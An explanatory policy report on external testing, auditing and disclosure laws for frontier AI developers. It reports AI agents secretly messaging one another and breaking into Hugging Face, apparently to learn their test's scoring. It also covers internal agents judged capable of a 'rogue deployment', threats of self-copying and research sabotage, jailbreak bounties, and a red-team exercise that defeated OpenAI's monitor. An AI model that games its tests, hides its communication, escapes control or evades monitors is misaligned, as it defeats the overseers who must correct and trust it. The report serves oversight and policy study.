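Bug bounties open testing to many more people. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single jailbreak that made GPT-5.5 answer all five of the programme's biology questions. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new jailbreak that works across many requests. Both programmes test how well models refuse harmful requests, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements, so the public may not learn what they found. xAI's programme covers only conventional security flaws and explicitly excludes the model's behaviour.

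### Government testers

Government institutes can see material that a company would hesitate to show a private firm. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototype safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content, and the monitoring models' written reasoning. Testers with this information can look for weak points instead of guessing where they might be. When their attacks fail, that is also better evidence that the safeguards work, since most real attackers would know much less.

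The government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but they are not always more open with the public. OpenAI said that CAISI and the UK institute prefer to keep some of their findings internal. There are good reasons for this when the findings concern weapons or national security, but it means a government may know of a problem that customers and independent researchers do not.

Anthropic named only the UK institute as an outside tester of Opus 4.7. Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta named a government institute in its answers.

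### When staff use the model first

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished their safety tests only after broad internal deployment, which the institute's questionnaire defined as many teams having access for normal use. The institute described OpenAI as the only company to disclose which came first, but its own records include an answer from Meta, which said its outside tests finished before broad internal deployment. It is unclear whether OpenAI's answer describes GPT-5, which the questionnaire listed as its leading model, or GPT-5.5, which OpenAI's other answers discuss.

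A test that finishes just before public release can protect the public from a dangerous model, but it comes too late to prevent harm from earlier use inside the company. Developers' staff use models as coding agents, with access to internal code and computing power. Before release, a misaligned agent could try to copy itself to another system or sabotage the company's research, perhaps including the safety tests for the next model.

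OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that strong hacking ability could remove an obstacle to a model escaping or sabotaging research, if the model were also inclined to do so and could work by itself for long periods. To catch such behaviour, OpenAI uses another AI model to read the full records of its internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and alert staff to suspicious actions. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use begins. OpenAI took a step in that direction by testing GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before using it internally, though outside testers may not have finished their own tests until after internal use began.

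Monitoring also needs outside checks. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring system. They found several new vulnerabilities. METR had run a similar exercise at Anthropic in the spring.

### METR's assessments of whole companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to a model release. METR tested the companies' most capable internal models, read the models' reasoning and received non-public information about how staff used them. It also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI tools at work.

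METR organised its findings around an agent's means, motive and opportunity to cause deliberate harm. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing. It did not conclude that any company had such agents running.

Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose. According to METR (2026), the companies had no editorial control over the public version and, except where METR noted otherwise, withheld nothing from it that was important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check the second claim, but it is much more useful than redacting without comment, because METR has put its reputation behind it.

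METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the exercise the most rigorous independent assessment to date of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR is not a neutral judge of its own work, but the access it describes goes well beyond what the four companies disclosed about ordinary testing before release. The assessment covered only agents that might cause harm inside a company, so it offers no reassurance about biological weapons or misuse by customers.

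METR seems to have shifted its attention from single models to companies. Its list of model evaluations has no entries between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. In that period it published the Frontier Risk Report and two of its reviews of Anthropic. It ran a second round of risk assessments from August to October. It also proposes that developers work with it to publish evidence on how much AI is speeding up their research, along with evidence about alignment and control.

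METR's reviews of Anthropic have become more regular. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, publishing its review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and of the section on automated research on 5 November. Reviewing successive reports lets METR check whether Anthropic has dealt with earlier criticisms.

#### Investigations after something goes wrong

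Several evaluations in 2026 reached real systems outside the companies' test environments. The best known was OpenAI's test in July, in which agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, added details missing from the first public accounts. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

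The investigation showed that, as well as strengthening the barrier between its tests and the internet, a company would need to check whether agents can communicate with each other and whether a test gives them reasons to attack its scoring system. A company that knew only of the break-in might have strengthened the barrier without making those checks.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose making outside scrutiny more like a financial audit. Auditors would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They could examine the internal workings of the company's models, its training processes and its governance records, and interview staff. The public would receive a summary or redacted report, while the board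 and sometimes regulators would see the full version.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify:

| Level | Where it stands | What an outsider could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best current practice, recommended as a minimum for all leading developers | A particular system has the properties the auditors describe, provided that the company gave them accurate information |
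| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | The conclusions also take account of risks across the company, and depend less on its own statements |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | The auditors checked still more of the company's systems and processes, and took less for granted |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | The company did not deceive the auditors about anything that materially affects the result |

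The levels rate the strength of an audit's evidence, not the safety of the company, so an AAL-2 audit could still conclude that a company's practices are poor. An AAL-1 audit could also find nothing wrong with a model that is dangerous. Distinguishing levels of evidence would help readers of today's model reports, which often use "external testing" for both a few days of questions and weeks of work with a helpful-only model.

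METR's Frontier Risk Report has some features of AAL-2, since METR used confidential information and looked beyond individual products. But the report concentrates on part of the risk from unintended behaviour by the AI system, which is one of four kinds of risk that Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover. The other three are deliberate misuse, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots or encouragement of self-harm.

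Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would also expire when their assumptions no longer hold. Auditors might re-examine governance at regular intervals, conduct an extra review after a serious incident or a new release, and use automated checks for faster changes. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included expiry conditions, a gap this would address.

Many of the people behind the proposal have a stake in its adoption. The lead author, Miles Brundage, works at AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and others work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that might carry them out. They are well placed to describe what an auditor needs, but less so to judge whether audits are worth the expense. According to the paper, being listed as an author does not mean endorsing every claim in it.

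### Why thorough audits are hard to arrange

#### Confidentiality

A proper audit requires information that a company has good reason to protect, such as how it trains its models and where its safeguards are weak. If too many people receive it, one of them may leak it to a competitor or an attacker. Brundage and colleagues suggest allowing a few auditors to see the most sensitive material at the company's offices, under strict confidentiality agreements. Another AI model could analyse material too sensitive to share directly, though the auditors would then have to trust that model.

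Confidentiality seems manageable, since financial auditors and security testers already handle secrets in comparable ways. It is harder to settle who decides what the public may read. If the company decides alone, it can present an embarrassing finding as a security risk. METR partly addresses this by stating whether the redactions affected its conclusions.

#### Too few qualified people

METR had early access to GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly. OpenAI said this was because METR had limited capacity and the two were already working on a longer collaboration. Apollo Research tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, while SecureBio and Irregular each worked for both OpenAI and Meta. Sharing testers makes the companies' results somewhat easier to compare, but if one of these organisations consistently overlooks a problem, several companies' reports may have the same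 gap.

An auditor would need expertise in AI evaluation, security and corporate governance, and a small organisation is unlikely to have all of it. Brundage and colleagues propose that organisations work together or subcontract parts of an audit. They also propose accrediting auditors and setting up a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed American companies. Accreditation would help customers and investors who can't judge an auditor by reputation, but strict requirements could keep new organisations out when the field badly needs them.

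#### Cost and who should bear it

The simplest arrangement is for the company to pay, as companies do for financial audits, but this gives auditors a reason to please their clients. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

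Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that filling in an audit card takes time from testers who may already be short of it, especially in small organisations. A sensible compromise would be to start with the items that take only a few sentences to report, such as who paid, which version the testers had and how long they had it.

Companies also need a reason to pay for audits. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 includes external auditors. Insurers and government customers could demand audits sooner, before they sign a contract.

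#### Speed

The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind reported giving an outside tester was two or three weeks. Some testers get much less. Apollo Research, for example, had three days with GPT-6 Astra. In that time a team can run tests it has already built, but it is unlikely to have time to design a new one, investigate a strange result and repeat the work on the final version of the model.

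The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed described a tension between careful evaluation and commercial pressure to release quickly. Several wanted standard timeframes. Without them, a tester that asks for two more weeks may be asking a company to delay a launch while a competitor's testers ask for no extra time.

Company-wide assessments avoid some of this pressure because they can continue between releases, but a developer may release a new model soon after the auditors finish. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

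### Evaluators inside the companies

Stationing outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies might solve both problems. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so without waiting for others. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same.

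An embedded evaluator could begin work while a model is still in training and see how staff use it before release. That would address the internal deployment gap much more directly than another fortnight of testing just before release. But working closely with a company's staff for months can make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them. Much would depend on who employs the evaluators, whether they can speak publicly without permission, and what happens if they object to a release.

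Since the pledges, METR has published outside work including two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR did not describe any of this in its announcements as work by embedded evaluators. It had already reviewed Anthropic's reports and tested that company's monitoring before September, so these projects are weak evidence that either company has begun to keep its promise.

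## Late or missing reports and the laws on disclosure

Most outside scrutiny starts with what a developer publishes, so a late report delays everyone who depends on it. Several developers have released models weeks before publishing the models' safety results, and OpenAI released one model without planning to publish a report.

Until 2026, no law required American developers to publish these reports, and they did so because they had promised to. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, describe the main promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies agreed to publish reports for all major releases more powerful than the current state of the art. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, they promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risk assessments, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion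 to the public benefit. The Seoul promise set no deadline.

| Model | Available to the public | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Deep Research | February 2025 | 22 days later |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Short card 22 days later, details on 28 April |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None planned |
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | Dated 20 August |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Preview in February 2026 | Dated 19 February, the week of release |
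| xAI, Grok 4.20 | Beta by 2 March 2026 | Dated 7 April |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | Reportedly missing at launch, since published |

### What the companies said

Google explained the lack of a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". According to TIME, its head of product for Gemini, Tulsee Doshi, said the company had already run safety tests and would publish a model card at the production launch. But days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google also gave the model to the UK AI Security Institute only after the release, too late for the institute's findings to affect the release.

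In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). That answer is defensible because the Seoul text sets no deadline, but a promise that a company can keep at any time is of little use to people deciding whether to rely on a new model.

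OpenAI gave a different reason for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it was "not a frontier model" (quoted in AllSides, 2025), and OpenAI pointed out that its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. This is a reasonable argument about capability, because a weaker model adds little danger if a stronger one is already available, but the weaker model may also refuse fewer harmful requests. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models that summer, GPT-4.1 often cooperated with simulated requests for help with bioweapons, while o3 behaved much better, so a report on o3 would not have revealed this problem to GPT-4.1's users.

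xAI did not answer questions about a report for Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had run dangerous capability evaluations but gave no results, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, although TIME was still reporting on 29 August that none had appeared. xAI later reported virology scores for Grok 4 far above those of human experts. For at least a month, the public could use the model without knowing this.

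#### The 2026 cases

Google handled the later preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro better, publishing a short model card on time. Swagath (2026) reported in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* that the preview reached developers in the week of 20 February 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card 19 February.

xAI was slower. Users of X were already trying the beta version of Grok 4.20 when Miller (2026) wrote *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* on 2 March. xAI also offered three versions of the beta to software developers, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*. Its model report is dated 7 April, at least five weeks after the beta began.

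Grok 4.5 followed on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). By then xAI was also calling itself SpaceXAI. The trade publication Forkast reported that the company had released the model with no model card or safety benchmarks. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* now exists, so the card was at most late. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported the same of the next model, which now has a card too.

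### When a report is due

Most of these disputes between companies and their critics are about whether an update is a new model, or whether a preview or limited release counts as deployment. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, deals with both questions. Its text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

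SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would not work under this law, because the definition does not depend on whether the company has a better model. GPT-4.1 would need a report if its training exceeded the limit, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did because OpenAI has not disclosed how much computation it used.

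Developers must also report on a "substantially modified version" of an existing model, but each large developer decides what counts as substantial and explains its criteria in its own safety framework. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) describes Grok 4.6 as a fine-tuning of Grok 4.5. A developer that set a high enough bar for "substantial" could call such a model a minor update and publish nothing, though xAI did publish a report for Grok 4.6.

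The definition of deployment is stricter. A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The only exception is access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. Calling a release a preview therefore does not exempt it, and giving access to even one paying customer counts as deployment. Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro to its free users would be very hard to fit into the exception, even though the company wanted their feedback, while giving a model to SecureBio for a biology test would easily fit. Cases in between are difficult, such as a month's access for a few trusted companies that both use the model and report problems.

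### What SB 53 requires

Every frontier developer must publish a basic report by the time it deploys a new frontier model, covering matters such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large frontier developers must also publish safety results. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their frameworks. They can do all this in a system card.

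Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The definition does not cover bias, environmental harm, or the suicides over which families have sued AI companies.

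A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it. Within 30 days of a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries under California's public records law, so the law gives the government information about internal deployment that it does not give outside researchers.

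Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but they must explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. Safety staff who report a violation have legal protection. That protection may be as important as the published documents, because outsiders can rarely see whether a company followed its own procedures.

### The law applied to Grok 4.20

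xAI's report on Grok 4.20 is a useful test because the company published it after the law took effect. xAI evidently considers itself covered, since its xAI framework of 30 December 2025 states that it complies with the Act.

The law would most clearly address the delay. If the beta counted as deployment and xAI had published no earlier version, the report came at least five weeks late. xAI would have a weak argument that beta users were evaluating the model, because people on X were using the product to answer political questions.

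SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside testers were involved, even if there were none. The card for the earlier Grok 4.1 didn't specify any outside testers, so readers can't tell whether there were any.

Whether the missing risk tier violates SB 53 is less certain. xAI did not say what score on the virology test would be dangerous. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous *capabilities*, but xAI's 1-in-20 limit for biology and chemistry is based on refusals. The Attorney General could argue that this does not meet the requirement. xAI could answer that the law only requires it to describe its approach.

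Other gaps would remain because SB 53 does not require xAI to explain or reduce the high rate at which Grok 4.20 attempted harmful agent tasks, or to keep reporting the error rates for its biology filter. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill prescribes no particular standards for companies' safety plans.

The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. xAI's mistaken comparison of Grok 4.20 with humans on gene-cloning questions probably did not violate it, because the report's table gave the correct figures and the law exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time.

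### Other laws

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and higher penalties for repeated violations. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
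|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Large developers of frontier models | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| What they disclose | Safety framework, summaries of risk assessments and results, extent of outside testing, incidents | Safety protocols and incidents | Safety framework, detailed model report, serious incidents |
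| To whom | The public, with internal-use summaries and incidents going to the state | The public and the state | Mainly the Commission's AI Office, with public summaries where necessary |
| When | By deployment for model reports, within 15 days for most incidents | Within 72 hours for incidents | Generally by the time the model enters the EU market |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

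For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's is $300 million, or 3%. California's law penalizes only large developers, so a smaller company that skips its basic report faces no fine under it.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, whereas California does not require developers to use third parties but does require them to disclose the extent to which they did.

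#### The EU's demands on test quality

The EU code comes closest to regulating the tests themselves. It does not name the tests a developer must run, but it calls for state-of-the-art evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Applying these three standards would expose many of the faults reviewers have found in model reports.

A test has internal validity if its result is free of errors in method. OpenAI's retired protein test fell short of this because a variable name gave the model a clue to the answer. A test has external validity if its result indicates how the model would behave outside the test. OpenAI's test of respect for warnings had a problem here, because models behaved worse in the test than in real use. A result is reproducible if others can obtain a consistent one. A regulator should at least ask why Anthropic's and METR's scores for the same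 model on the same research tasks differ so much.

Developers send much of this evidence to the AI Office without publishing it. This lets them include details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders must trust the office to have the staff and the will to challenge weak evidence. California's summaries are public but may contain too little detail to reveal a bad test.

### Enforcement so far

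The first prominent complaint under SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February 2026. The model's report was on time, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not followed its own framework, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI classified as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project read OpenAI's framework as requiring extra safeguards at that level against a model that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. It found no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before release. OpenAI replied that it needed them only if High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it had concluded from proxy tests and the judgment of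 internal experts that the model lacked that ability.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the model report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. OpenAI also admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

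Two features of the law could weaken OpenAI's position. The good-faith exception covers false statements but not a failure to follow the framework, so an honest misreading would not necessarily excuse a breach. The law also requires a developer that changes its framework to publish the change with a justification. If a court decided that the note in the model report had changed the framework's meaning, it would then have to decide whether the note met that requirement.

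California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, but the case still shows what SB 53 changed. In 2025 xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 in apparent breach of its new safety policy, which Drew reported as Governor Gavin Newsom was signing the law. xAI risked only embarrassment then, whereas similar conduct by a large developer could now lead to a fine.

But holding companies to what they write also gives them a reason to write vaguely. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that five companies had published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It judged that these had "weak teeth" because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority over decisions.

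#### The OpenAI subpoena

California's larger investigation began with an incident rather than a report. At the end of September 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company, including its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) refers to California laws in general and does not name SB 53.

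OpenAI may not have had to report the attack under SB 53. Most of the incidents that the law covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages that the company did not know about, which might count if the agents were deceiving OpenAI. If they had only found an open channel, the break-in, which involved about 700 agents, could fall outside the law's definition.

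#### The Commission's powers

The European Commission could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. It can request information from a developer, evaluate its models and impose fines, including for incorrect answers. A request is not a finding that the developer broke the law. Requests may also never become public, so an absence of known requests is poor evidence that developers are complying.

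#### A challenge to disclosure itself

xAI is suing to overturn another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that this compels speech in breach of the First Amendment. On 5 March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

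The case could still affect safety reports. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* cites legal experts who fear that a broad ruling on appeal could undermine disclosure laws across the country, even if xAI loses. Federal action could also weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. Bonta says he has already opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

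### Who checks the companies

Two California measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, are about auditors. As first written in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified companies some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 originally proposed a public register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.

A register would help customers see who is auditing a company, but not whether the auditor is any good. Legal protection would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it is riskier because they would also have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Its value would therefore depend on how strictly the state supervised certifiers.

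At the federal level there is only a voluntary agreement, which no one can enforce in court. President Trump and leading AI companies signed this White House accord in September 2026, and it includes internal controls and outside auditors. Google's record with its 2023 promise is a reason for caution, although an outside auditor could at least notice if a company broke the accord.

### Should the law prescribe tests?

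In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, and convened a group of experts to advise on a replacement. State Senator Scott Wiener explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he based SB 53 on their report and its "trust, but verify" approach. Critics think he gave up too much. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill's safety and liability provisions. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, describes the law's minimum requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

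The case for stricter rules is that developers have had years to agree on tests and have not done so. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it declared that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but standardises only the headings. Two companies could comply fully and still publish results that readers cannot compare, and a company could comply by running a very easy test.

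However, legislatures are badly placed to choose tests, because tests quickly become too easy and companies can train their models to pass them. Detailed mandates might also be easier to challenge in court, particularly if they require developers to publish judgements about risk as well as facts.

Some critics also think the release date is the wrong thing to regulate, because models that companies use internally pose the greater danger. This is a good reason to want more than a report at launch, and SB 53's regular summaries on internal use are a start. But the danger from internal use does not excuse a late report, because customers can start misusing a model on the day they get access.

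The law could also require developers to identify the version tested, the number of attempts and how they treated refusals, as voluntary reporting standards already recommend. It would not need to dictate which tests they run. Developers have this information on file. It reveals little to an attacker, and SB 53 already allows redactions where it might reveal more. A company could still choose an easy test, but the choice would be much easier to spot.

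By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department has reason to examine the computing threshold closely, since an efficient developer could build a dangerous model below it. This review does not cover what a report must contain, so the legislature would have to take that up separately. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.
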